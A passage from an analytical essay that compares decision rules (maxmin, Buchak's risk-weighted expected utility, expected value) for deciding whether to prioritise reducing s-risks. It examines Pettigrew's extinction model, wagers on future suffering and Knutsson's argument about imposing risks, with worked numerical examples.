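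It doesn't support the second half, which is to judge each option by its most pessimistic distribution. The donor could instead prefer one option to another only if it does better under every admissible distribution. Mogensen used a permissive rule of this kind in *Maximal cluelessness* (2021) to argue that the priorities effective altruists usually recommend are hard to defend, given how uncertain their long-term effects are.

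The difference shows up when the targeted programme might backfire. Suppose it will make the worst future either a tenth better or a tenth worse, the chance that it helps is between a quarter and three-quarters, and p is at most 0.001. At worst, the targeted programme then leaves 1,240 units in expectation and the broad one 1,152, so under maxmin expected utility she funds the broad one. Under the permissive rule she can't rank them, because the targeted programme leaves only 1,140 if its chance of helping is three-quarters and p is 0.001.

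DiGiovanni's advice to suspend judgment fits the permissive rule better. If every strategy has unforeseen effects that could help or harm, the broad programme has a wide range too, and the donor may be unable to rank the strategies. She could use maxmin expected utility to choose anyway, but the choice would then come from her pessimism, because her evidence doesn't make a one-quarter chance of helping more credible than a three-quarters chance.

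One attraction of the rule for specialists in s-risks is that it favours projects with well-understood effects, which DiGiovanni thinks targeted work often has. If the donor could establish that the targeted programme had at least a 0.9 chance of helping, it would leave at most 1,110 units, and she would fund it.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's theory is for people who have probabilities for the possible outcomes. It lets them give bad outcomes more weight than expected value does, without giving the worst outcome the infinite weight it has in Easwaran's extension of the theory.

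In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) explains the calculation with a decision about whether to leave a dull, stable job for a start-up. The present job has a value of 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of failure (value 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected value is 4.01, so someone who goes by expected value slightly prefers the start-up.

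One can reach the same total by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. The employee is sure of at least 1. She has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2 on top of that, and a 1% chance of one more:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

Buchak's theory allows her to care less about improvements that she might not get. She applies a risk function R to each probability before multiplying. If R(x) = x², the 80% becomes 0.64, the 30% becomes 0.09 and the 1% becomes 0.0001:

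1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1001

She now keeps her present job, as she would under maximin, which values the start-up at only 1.

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that cannot be explained by the familiar idea that people are cautious because extra money brings less and less benefit. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Under expected value, the first preference requires 11% of the value of $1 million to exceed 10% of the value of $5 million, and the second requires the opposite. With R(x) = x², someone who values $5 million twice as much as $1 million, for example, can consistently have both preferences.

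Buchak thinks a wide range of risk functions is rational, because knowing how likely and how good the outcomes are does not settle how to combine them into a single figure. She considers fewer of them reasonable. A person who never leaves home because she might have a car accident can be consistent, but she cares too little about everything else that could happen. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, cites Buchak's rough estimate that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. For a risk function of the form R(x) = xᵏ, the limit is a k of about 2.6.

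This much caution has surprisingly little effect in the donor's table. If p is small, the weight of the worst future is about k times p, so setting k = 2 roughly doubles it. But this also nearly doubles the weight of the bad future, where the broad programme helps most. The donor therefore switches to the targeted programme at a p of about 0.00027, rather than 0.00038 under expected value. Even at Buchak's limit, the threshold falls only to about 0.00024. For someone choosing between these programmes, a better estimate of p would usually matter more than her attitude to risk.

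### Pettigrew's model of survival and extinction

Risk aversion can have much more dramatic effects when futures may also be extremely good. Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are those that improve the very long-term future. Longtermists usually want to prevent human extinction, because the future could be long and happy. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) asks what follows if longtermists replace expected value with Buchak's theory.

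His model has four futures. The unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life, so ten billion people living for a billion years could produce 10¹⁹ units. He assumes that the most miserable future is as bad as the best one is good. The last column gives each future's weight when R(x) = x^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
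| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A donor can do nothing or give to one of two invented charities. The Happy Future Fund makes extinction slightly less likely. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity and makes extinction more likely by the same amount. In both cases the other three futures keep their relative probabilities.

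Pettigrew calls the size of this change "one in ten thousand" but writes it as 1/10⁵, which is one in 100,000. The version published in *The Monist* in 2024 has the same mismatch. His formulas use one in 100,000, which fits his estimate that the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected value. One in ten thousand would give ten billion. The ranking of the charities is the same either way.

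Expected value ranks the Happy Future Fund first and the Quiet End Foundation last, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Pettigrew finds that the order reverses under the risk function xᵏ when k is above 1.5, but it already reverses at a k of about 1.41. Someone that cautious would be roughly indifferent between creating 38 happy lives for certain and a coin toss for 100 or none, which does not seem extreme.

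The weights at k = 1.5 explain the reversal. The miserable future's weight is 1.5 times its probability. Because the happy future is a very unlikely improvement, its weight falls by a factor of 316, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million. The happy future used to count for a hundred times as much as the miserable one, and now counts for about a fifth as much.

The Quiet End Foundation makes every future except extinction a little less likely. Under the new weights, the lower chance of misery adds about 15 million units. The lower chance of a happy future subtracts nearly 5 million, and the lower chance of a mediocre one about 1.5 million, which leaves a gain of almost 9 million. The verdict therefore comes more from removing nearly all the weight on the best future than from adding weight to the worst.

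This depends heavily on the shape of the risk function. The function R(x) = 0.4x + 0.6x² satisfies all of Buchak's requirements. It makes a coin toss for 100 happy lives or none worth 35 certain ones, so a donor who uses it is very slightly more cautious about coin tosses than one with k = 1.5. But the happy future keeps 40% of its original weight and the miserable one gets 1.6 times its own, so the happy future still counts for 25 times as much as the miserable one, and the Happy Future Fund comes first again. Pettigrew tries many values of k, but he tests only power functions, so his results don't show that moderate caution in general favours extinction.

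### Changing the values and probabilities

The assumption that the worst future is exactly as bad as the best is good also matters. Pettigrew considers the possibility that art, science and other achievements make a happy future better without making a miserable one worse. At k = 1.5, tripling the value of the happy future would put the Happy Future Fund first. At k = 1.6, its value would have to be more than eight times as high. Counting animals or artificial minds wouldn't change the ranking if it multiplied every value by the same factor.

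One could also hold that extreme suffering is much worse than extreme happiness is good. If the miserable future were just over a hundred times as bad as the happy one is good, expected value alone would put the Quiet End Foundation first. Strongly suffering-focused values are therefore enough to reach this result, and risk aversion may also be enough on its own.

Pettigrew finds that the result holds at k = 1.5 and above whatever the prior probability of extinction, and for a wide range of changes in that probability. But neither of these affects how likely the miserable future is compared with the happy one, and the result is sensitive to that. If the miserable future's probability were 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the Happy Future Fund would come first at k = 1.5. At 1 in a billion, it would come first at every k within Buchak's limit, because the mediocre future alone would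 outweigh the miserable one.

He also asks what happens if each charity spends part of its money on making the surviving futures better. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund then quickly overtakes the Quiet End Foundation. Greater risk aversion requires a larger improvement, and at k = 2 the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead even when the chance of a happy future relative to a miserable one rises eighteenfold.

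The choice of charities is a bigger limitation. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) points out that people who want to avoid a miserable future can work on its causes directly, for example by trying to prevent permanent totalitarianism. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, replacing misery with a mediocre or happy future is better than replacing it with extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk.

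Pettigrew's own numbers make this objection very strong. The Quiet End Foundation cuts the probability of the miserable future by only about one part in 100,000. At k = 1.5, a charity that cut it by the same amount by making a mediocre future more likely would be worth about 15 million weighted units, compared with less than 9 million for the Quiet End Foundation. If that charity cut the probability by a tenth, it would be worth about 150 billion. So even if the donor accepts Pettigrew's values, probabilities and risk function, she has a much better reason to fund work on s-risks than to hasten extinction.

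Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that a Quiet End Foundation could exist. Voluntary extinction would need everyone to cooperate, and they think more realistic ways of hastening extinction would be violent. Failed attempts could make a long, miserable future more likely by leaving survivors in a damaged world with less international cooperation.

### Choosing for people with other attitudes to risk

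So far the argument applies only to donors who are themselves risk-averse. Pettigrew uses Buchak's Risk Principle to extend it to everyone. Under this principle, when you decide for someone else, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise choose as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and relieve a pulled muscle a little. You might risk heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice, because you can't be sure he would accept the risk. She adds that you should use heat if a pulled muscle is incredibly unlikely, so the principle doesn't let a remote possibility of harm outweigh everything else.

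In her paper on climate policy, Buchak applies the same thinking to future people, whose attitudes nobody knows. She recommends giving more weight to a policy's worse consequences but still some to the better ones. Her approach often agrees with the precautionary principle, but it also takes account of what precautions cost.

Pettigrew accepts the basic idea but finds the principle too strong. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that your acquaintance would refuse a risk, he thinks it would be odd for the acquaintance to blame you for taking it on their behalf. Pettigrew would combine the attitudes that people have or might have, giving extra weight to the cautious ones, but only when someone might come to harm. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section and cannot consult them. Five would go on and three would rather turn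 back, and he thinks she should turn back. Since most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, he concludes that even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose cautiously for them. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to Mogensen, he defends the simplest case, in which everyone affected shares an attitude to risk and you know what it is. He argues that you should then use that attitude.

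Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climbers case more simply by saying that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may carry out a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient, even if she knows nothing about his general attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see no good reason to take complaints about too much risk more seriously than complaints about too little. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, goes further and argues that people choosing for others should reject risk aversion altogether and maximise expected welfare.

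Mogensen shows that respecting people's attitudes to risk can conflict with caring only about how good outcomes are. In his example, Afryea and Beom-seok both have the preferences that Allais described. One policy gives Afryea a certain $1 million and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million. The other gives Afryea a gamble she likes less and Beom-seok an 11% chance of $1 million. Both prefer the first policy. But Mogensen arranges the lottery so that, whichever ticket comes up, the two policies give the same prizes and differ at most in who gets which. If the two people benefit equally from money, neither policy can have a better outcome than the other.

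Someone who respects Afryea and Beom-seok's attitudes to risk should presumably choose the first policy. To reach that choice, she has to evaluate each person's prospects using that person's own attitude, then combine the results. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare in each future and applies a risk function to the totals, which makes the two policies equal. Mogensen argues that this is the wrong method for anyone whose reason for caution is respect for other people.

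The person-by-person method fails for extinction, however, because almost all future people would exist in only some of the possible futures. Mogensen thinks it makes no sense to ask how good a gamble is for someone who would exist under only some of its outcomes. The appeal to respect therefore gives little support to using a cautious risk function for the long-term future.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that present choices can affect future people's attitudes to risk. They imagine a woman deciding when to have a child. A child born now would have an equal chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, and would grow up risk-averse. A different child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude would favour having waited and the second child's would favour having gone ahead, so whichever she chooses, she should have chosen the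 other.

She could avoid this by judging each option by the attitudes people would have if she chose it. But then she might have to raise a child in a slightly worse place merely because children there grow up more willing to take risks, and so would think better of the same gamble. These are strong objections to using future people's attitudes to risk, but they don't apply to a donor who is cautious on her own account, and Pettigrew's original argument still applies to her.

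### Whether the verdict refutes the rule

One response to Pettigrew's model is that no sensible theory could recommend ending humanity to avoid a one-in-ten-million danger when a wonderful future is a hundred times as likely. This response has some force, because Buchak's theory is appealing partly because it makes sense of how cautious people choose. Few people who would take a certain 38 units of benefit over a coin toss for 100 would also choose extinction in Pettigrew's case.

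But expected value also has startling consequences in the same model. Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children would add about 7,000 years of life. Raising the chance of the long happy future by one in a million billion would add 10,000 units in expectation, so expected value favours that over saving the children. If a counterintuitive verdict about enormous stakes and tiny probabilities were enough to refute a theory, both theories would be refuted. It is more reasonable to attribute the verdict in Pettigrew's case to the power function, since another function that implies the same caution about coin tosses gives the opposite ranking.

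Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give an example that is harder to dismiss, because its probabilities are not tiny. Two planets will either both become utopias, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias. Each utopia is worth 100, each dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. With R(x) = x², the gamble on either planet has a value of −2, so humanity would rather go extinct than take it. Suppose humanity could instead wait, with an even chance of developing technology that would let it prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. Going extinct at once is worth −2, while waiting is worth −15.5, even though waiting does no harm and might let humanity stop a gamble it considers unacceptable.

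The reason is that waiting adds a middling outcome in which both planets are empty. It lowers the chance of a utopia on the other planet from 70% to 35%. Squaring those probabilities gives the utopia a weight of 0.49 without waiting and about 0.12 with it. The weight of a dystopia falls less, from 0.51 to about 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is enough reason to abandon Buchak's theory. They conclude that wanting to avoid great suffering differs from wanting to avoid great risks, since the first gives humanity a reason to wait and the second can give it a reason not to.

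Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction. In the 2022 version, he expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject either the longtermist's theory of value or the consequentialism behind it (the view that the best actions are those with the best outcomes), but he is agnostic about whether they should. In the published version, he says his conclusions seem wrong to him but he cannot find the mistake in the argument. He hopes to make people think harder about how risk should figure in moral decisions, not to persuade them to give their money elsewhere or abandon longtermism.

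## Which kind of reasoning the published arguments use

The best-known arguments for prioritising s-risks use expected value, although their authors rarely calculate it. One test is whether an author's conclusion would change if the worst futures were a thousand times less likely. In the donor's table, the targeted programme prevents 100 units when p is one in a thousand but only 0.1 when p is one in a million, while the broad programme prevents 38 in both cases. This change in p makes her switch to the broad programme if she uses expected value, but she keeps funding the targeted one if she uses maximin.

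Someone who uses expected value also has to show that people can do something about the worst futures and that others aren't already doing it.

### How the authors treat probability

In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel gave no figure for the probability of s-risks but claimed that they are not much less likely than human extinction from AI. Both could come from superintelligent AI, which people concerned about extinction already take seriously. He thinks anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks has to explain why.

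The comparison works better as a challenge to people who already fear AI than as an estimate, because someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten can accept it, and so can someone who puts it at one in a million. A shared cause also doesn't make two outcomes equally likely, since an AI system could wipe out humanity without creating any minds that suffer. But an s-risk doesn't require extinction. Daniel points out that the first artificial minds might be unable to communicate in words, so people could make huge numbers of them suffer without noticing.

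He also told his audience, "This is not Pascal's wager!" He argued that Pascal, who wanted to avoid hell, had no evidence that one kind of hell was more likely than another, whereas worries about s-risks have a scientific basis. This is a good answer to the complaint that s-risks are arbitrary speculation, but it doesn't address the complaint that they are too unlikely to matter, because good evidence can also show that something is very unlikely. To answer the second complaint, he needs the comparison with extinction.

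DiGiovanni is more cautious about this comparison, writing in his guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. He and Daniel could both be right, since Daniel was talking about s-risks in general. But if the worst s-risks account for most expected suffering, their probability matters more than the chance that at least one s-risk occurs.

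DiGiovanni also acknowledges that the case for focusing on the worst outcomes assumes they are "not so extremely unlikely as to be practically irrelevant". He notes that nobody has direct evidence of s-risks and that most intelligent agents want things other than suffering. But he argues that technology could enable powerful agents to cause far more suffering than they can now, and that they might have incentives to do so even if they don't want suffering for its own sake.

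His guide builds on earlier work by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, whom he credits with defining s-risks as cosmically significant suffering. He takes from Gloor the condition that steering from the worst outcomes to the median future would prevent many times more suffering than steering from the median future to one with none. Read literally, this compares amounts of suffering and ignores their probabilities. Suppose the worst future contains 1,000,000 units of suffering and the median one 1,000. Moving from the worst to the median then prevents 999 times as much as moving from the median to zero. But if the worst future has a probability of one in a million and the median one a probability of 0.9, reducing suffering in the worst future to the median level prevents about 1 unit in expectation, while eliminating it in the median future prevents 900. So the condition supports a focus on the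 worst outcomes only if they are not extremely unlikely.

Baumann (2020) makes the role of probability explicit in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*. He adapts a model of Gloor's with three futures: one without severe suffering, one with about as much as today and one in which an s-risk occurs. He defines a worst-case focus as the claim that preventing the s-risk is most important "even when taking into account a lower probability". He finds it hard to argue that s-risks are unlikely enough to offset the difference in scale, but warns that taking expected values seriously can easily turn into Pascalian reasoning.

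Baumann starts from expected value, but his conclusion is more modest than that reasoning alone suggests. If an s-risk would be a million times as bad as today's suffering and had a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would add a thousand times as much to expected suffering as today's suffering continuing with certainty. Yet he thinks further work on s-risks is "not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". One reason may be that s-risks are much harder to reduce, a possibility he mentions in a footnote. He also considers cluster thinking, which means weighing many separate arguments instead of letting one decide.

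A thousandfold cut in probability would overturn such a modest conclusion. Even if work on s-risks were ten times as valuable as other work, the cut would make it a hundredth as valuable as other work, assuming its value is proportional to the probability. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes the general point that a risk that is orders of magnitude less likely is orders of magnitude less promising to work on, other things being equal, but that this is no reason to dismiss it out of hand.

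The post suggests one in a million as a very conservative boundary for calling a probability Pascalian. Baumann's later book, *Avoiding the Worst*, gives a lower bound of 0.001, which a thousandfold cut would reduce to that level. According to Rozas, the book's case depends on the risks not being negligible and on present actions being able to change their likelihood. The book concentrates on s-risks that are "both realistic and avoidable", a restriction maximin would not require.

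*Non-Negligible*, an unsigned and undated essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, gives four reasons to think s-risks are too likely to ignore. Many separate routes could lead to one. Cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before. New technologies may open routes that nobody can foresee. Finally, future populations may be so large that a disaster affecting only a tiny fraction of them would still count as an s-risk.

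The last reason makes an s-risk more likely without changing the odds of any particular kind of disaster, because more disasters are big enough to qualify in a larger population. The essay concludes that s-risks deserve "proportional moral weight", and says that taking them seriously doesn't mean they eclipse every other moral concern. Maximin would give them priority over almost everything else.

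### Wagers on a worse world

Writers on s-risks sometimes discuss wagers, which can sound like maximin but still depend on probabilities. *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering* (Baumann 2020) discusses acting as if a hypothesis were true because one could do much more good if it is. Suppose one project would prevent 1,000 units of suffering, but only in a hostile world, and another would prevent 1 unit, but only in a friendly world. Under expected value, the first project is better if the hostile world's probability is above one in 1,001, so a wager can favour preparing for something unlikely.

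Baumann considers wagers that the world is large, that it is bad and that it is tractable, meaning that people today can do a lot to improve it. These wagers can conflict. If future powers are unwilling to compromise, there will be more suffering to prevent, but if they are willing, they will be easier to influence. Suppose a hostile civilisation would cause 1,000,000 units of suffering, of which one could prevent 0.1%, and a cooperative one would cause 10,000, of which one could prevent 10%. Either way one could prevent 1,000 units, so by expected value one should prepare for whichever is more likely. A follower of maximin would prepare for the hostile one at any probability above zero.

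He also describes a possible limit on wagers called a leverage penalty. If a hypothesis implies that you can affect a trillion other beings, very few people can be in your position, so you should start with a very low probability that you are. A penalty exactly proportional to your supposed impact would cancel the wager. But it lowers only this starting probability, and strong evidence could still convince you that you are in such a position.

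Baumann recommends moderate changes in response to wagers and warns against confusing wagers with beliefs. Someone can prepare for a hostile world without thinking it likely. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, he explains that the answer to that question determines how far to accept "Pascalian" wagers about terrible futures.

The main texts treat probability as follows:

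| Text | Estimate or bound | Why the probability is not negligible | Tractability and neglectedness | Effect of a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's talk | "not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk" | Shared technologies and routes that need no malice | Considers both; "at least minimally tractable" | The comparison with extinction fails |
| DiGiovanni's guide | Worst s-risks "much less likely" than extinction | Growing technological power and incentives to misuse it | Considers both | The conclusion holds only if the worst futures are bad enough to compensate |
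| Baumann on the case for s-risks | None | "hard to argue that the probability of an s-risk is so tiny" | Considers both | The conclusion fails |
| Baumann on wagers | None | Not argued; "moderate updates seem reasonable" | Treats both as possible wagers | Each wager is a thousand times weaker |
| Baumann's book | At least 0.001, according to Rozas | The risks are "realistic" | Present actions can change the risk | The bound falls to one in a million |
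| Center for Reducing Suffering essay | "We cannot calculate the precise probability" | Many routes, precedents, technology and population | No comparison with other causes | The result depends on what counts as negligible |

### The usual argument, premise by premise

Both Baumann and DiGiovanni divide the case for s-risks into three premises, about the long-term future, suffering and the worst outcomes. Dividing it further makes it easier to see where probabilities come in:

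1. Future beings matter as much as present ones. (Needs no probabilities.)
2. People today can predictably improve the long-term future. (Needs probabilities.)
3. Preventing severe suffering is among the most important moral aims. (Needs no probabilities.)
4. Some possible futures contain vastly more severe suffering than others. (Needs no probabilities.)
5. Those futures are likely enough to account for much of expected suffering. (Needs probabilities.)
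6. Extra work on them would reduce expected suffering more than the same work elsewhere. (Needs probabilities.)
7. Reducing s-risks should therefore be a top priority.

Premise 3 is a moral claim here, but Baumann notes that pessimism about the future can also support a focus on suffering. Even people who care a great deal about creating happiness may do the most good by preventing a moral catastrophe if one seems likely, though this version of the argument does need probabilities.

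The most common objection to premise 2 is that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. DiGiovanni replies that the world may soon enter a state that lasts for a very long time, perhaps because an AI system with fixed goals takes control. People would still need a forecast, but a shorter one, covering only which state their actions make more likely and which states are more prone to s-risks.

A follower of maximin could drop premise 5 and replace premise 6 with the claim that some available option makes the worst outcome less bad. The result would be close to the argument Daniel rejected, that preventing s-risks is best simply because they are so bad.

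Baumann also departs from maximin in his discussion of bias. He thinks people wrongly prefer reducing suffering from 10 units to 0 over reducing it from 100 to 90, because solving a whole problem feels more worthwhile. He considers the two equally good because each prevents 10 units. If these were the levels of suffering in two possible futures, someone using maximin would always choose to improve the future with 100 units.

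### Do many small chances add up?

The argument from many routes appears in several of these texts. As the Center for Reducing Suffering essay puts it, avoiding an s-risk means avoiding every kind of s-risk. If there are n independent routes and each has probability q, the chance that at least one leads to an s-risk is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The result depends heavily on q and on whether the routes really are independent:

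| Number of routes | Probability of each | Chance of at least one, if independent | Chance of at least one, if all occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

The combined chance can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so ten routes can make an s-risk at most ten times as likely as the average route. Reaching Baumann's figure of 0.001 would take about a thousand independent routes, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Combining routes can therefore turn modest probabilities into a substantial one, but it does little when the probabilities are minute.

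Each route may also depend on several conditions. Suppose vast suffering among digital minds requires that such minds can suffer, that someone creates enormous numbers of them, that their lives are bad and that nobody intervenes. If each condition has a one-in-ten chance of being met given the earlier ones, the route has a one-in-10,000 chance. The chance that at least one of ten such independent routes occurs would be about one in 1,000.

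The routes are unlikely to be fully independent. The essay is correct that industrial animal farming on a cosmic scale would remain a danger even if digital minds proved impossible. But both dangers might depend on civilisation surviving and spreading through space. Suppose ten routes each have a 1% chance and all require the same development, which has a 10% chance. If the routes are independent once that development has happened, the chance of at least one s-risk is 6.5%, compared with 9.6% if they were fully independent. If the shared development has a 2% chance and each route still has a 1% chance, the total falls to about 2%.

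Estimates of how likely s-risks are also depend on how people count the routes to them. Dividing "a cruel dictator takes power" into ten scenarios, one for each way he might do it, doesn't make a cruel dictator any more likely, so each scenario should get only part of the original probability. If someone instead gives 1% to every scenario she can imagine, her estimate will rise with each one she adds.

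Correlation affects expected value less than these figures suggest. Suppose ten routes each have a 1% chance of adding 1,000,000 units of suffering. Expected suffering is 100,000 units whether the routes are independent or always happen together, because happening together makes a disaster less likely but proportionally larger. This assumes that each route adds the same amount whatever else happens, which would be false if the routes competed for the same resources. Authors can therefore argue that expected suffering is large without assuming independence, but they need that assumption to argue that an s-risk is reasonably likely.

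Having many independent routes also makes s-risks harder to prevent. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance of leading to an s-risk, completely blocking one lowers the chance of at least one s-risk only from about 9.6% to 8.6%. If all ten depend on one development, preventing it would block them all. So correlation can weaken the case for working on s-risks by making them less probable overall, but it can also strengthen the case by making them easier to tackle.

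### "Worst case" as a subject of research

"Worst case" can mean either a subject of research or the outcome that decides a choice under maximin. Baumann calls one chapter of his book "Should we focus on worst-case outcomes?", and DiGiovanni recommends trying to avoid the worst *plausible* outcomes, "accounting for tractability". A researcher can study the worst futures without accepting maximin, because she thinks that is where her work will prevent the most suffering.

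The same is true of "worst-case AI safety", a name for research on how AI could cause suffering on a vast scale and how to prevent it. Daniel gives a toy example of how this work differs from preventing extinction. A guarantee that a superintelligent AI system would shut down after 1,000 years would do little to stop it from killing everyone, but would prevent it from causing suffering for longer than that.

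In one of DiGiovanni's examples, AI safety researchers have to compare probabilities. Teaching an AI system to care about suffering could be disastrous if an error reversed its goal. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. A system indifferent to suffering is less likely to seek it out, but might still cause it as a by-product. Because of risks like this, DiGiovanni doubts that work on aligning AI with human values reliably reduces s-risks. Maximin would not help choose between the two kinds of system if their worst cases were equally bad.

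Daniel's talk, Baumann's two essays, *Non-Negligible* and DiGiovanni's discussion of priorities don't mention maximin or minimax regret. Baumann comes closest when he mentions the precautionary principle in his overview of wagers, but he treats it as one more case of acting on a possibility because the stakes are high. Mendola applies maximin to risks, but as part of a general theory of pleasure and pain.

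### Knutsson's argument about imposing risks

The philosopher Simon Knutsson defends priorities similar to those of other writers on s-risks, but his reasons fit neither maximin nor expected value. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), he starts from the idea that exposing someone to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent is hard to justify, and that greater benefits to other people are not enough to justify it.

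Knutsson thinks imposing a risk is worse when the possible harm is great, when the person exposed has not agreed to it, and when the benefit goes to someone else, perhaps the person who decided to take the risk. He imagines a hermit who swims for pleasure despite the danger of drowning, and whose death would affect nobody. The hermit's swim seems much less objectionable than risking another person's life to make yourself rich. Knutsson would judge the two cases differently even if the chance of death and the size of the benefit were the same, because different people bear the risk. Expected value and maximin take account of who bears a risk only if that changes how good or bad the outcomes are.

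The most distinctive part of Knutsson's argument concerns pure benefits, meaning benefits that do not reduce anything bad. In one example, you are driving a badly injured person to hospital. Driving less cautiously than usual slightly increases the danger to pedestrians but gives the patient a good chance of avoiding chronic pain. Knutsson thinks you should do it, but that you couldn't justify driving that way only to make someone's pleasure more intense. Someone who maximises expected value would treat the two drives alike if the extra pleasure were worth as much as avoiding the pain.

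He applies this to plans for settling space and creating vast numbers of happy beings. Such a future might also contain extreme suffering, perhaps more intense than anything possible today. The victims could not have consented. They would also probably not be the individuals who would have been happy had things gone well, because the good and bad futures would differ so much. So the plan exposes some beings to a risk of terrible suffering for the sake of happiness that others might have. If the aim is scientific progress or a flourishing civilisation rather than anyone's happiness, he compares the plan to accepting misery and death among innocent people for the sake of national glory.

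Preventing extinction raises the same problem, because survival allows new beings to exist and suffer. Knutsson regards a violent extinction as terrible for the people who die, but he counts it as a very large number of personal disasters, not as a further kind of loss. He adds that there is something selfish about a group securing its own survival if that puts future beings at greater risk.

He therefore thinks that measures to prevent extinction or create a flourishing future should generally also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least not increase it. For example, he suggests helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. This relieves suffering now and may discourage later wars, which could escalate into an s-risk.

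Probability still matters to Knutsson, who approves of the drive to hospital provided the extra danger to pedestrians is marginal and the patient has a good chance of benefiting. He also says that a plan is more problematic the more extreme suffering it risks. But he gives no formula for combining the size of a harm with its probability, or threshold below which a risk is acceptable. If settling space became a thousand times less likely to cause extreme suffering, his objection would presumably weaken, but it isn't clear whether it would disappear.

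### Objections to Knutsson's argument

People often impose small risks on strangers without asking. Someone who drives to the cinema slightly endangers pedestrians, and few people think she needs their consent. Knutsson could say that her trip is not for a pure benefit, since he notes that entertainment may relieve boredom. By that standard, settling space may not be for a pure benefit either, because it might lead to new medicines or save people from a disaster on Earth. Most large projects would bring both relief and extra happiness, so he needs to say how much relief justifies how much risk.

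The philosopher Christian Munthe gives harms extra weight in a theory that Knutsson cites. Giving them extra weight would help with mixed cases. But multiplying each harm by its probability and a fixed extra weight is a form of expected value that counts harm more heavily than benefit, and it no longer takes into account who consented or who gets the benefit.

People also disagree about whether creating someone can count as imposing a risk on them. Most victims of a bad future would never have existed if humanity had died out, so it isn't obvious that anyone made them worse off. This is a version of the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not exist without it. *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer 2024) offers a solution that supports part of Knutsson's argument. On Pummer's view, the suffering in a life is a reason that can require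 people not to create it, but the happiness in a life never requires them to create it.

But Pummer also thinks that the happiness in a life can help make creating that life permissible. If the happiness of some future people can offset a risk of suffering for others in this way, a plan to settle space might be permissible even though it offers only pure benefits. Knutsson's argument against such plans therefore needs more than the claim that there is no duty to create happy people.

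His claim that the victims and beneficiaries would be different individuals also fits some futures better than others. People who live long enough to take part in settling space might enjoy a good outcome or suffer in a bad one, and they could also consent. The objection is strongest for people born much later, whose existence would depend on how events turned out.

Doing nothing can also be risky. If Vinding is right that humanity might prevent alien civilisations from causing suffering, human extinction could leave the victims of those civilisations without help. Knutsson thinks that a person who decides not to have a child may not be imposing the risks the child would have reduced, though he doesn't rely on this. Anyone who did could end up favouring a future with more suffering because nobody actively caused that suffering. Knutsson's argument allows a better response, because settling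 space to stop others' suffering would not be for a pure benefit. He would then have to compare the suffering settlers might prevent with the suffering they might cause, which requires at least rough probabilities.

A more basic limitation is that a reason not to impose a risk is not necessarily a reason to spend money reducing it. A donor who has nothing to do with settling space could follow all of Knutsson's principles and still give her money to a hospital. To persuade her to fund work on s-risks instead, Knutsson has to appeal to the importance of severe suffering and to what her money would achieve.

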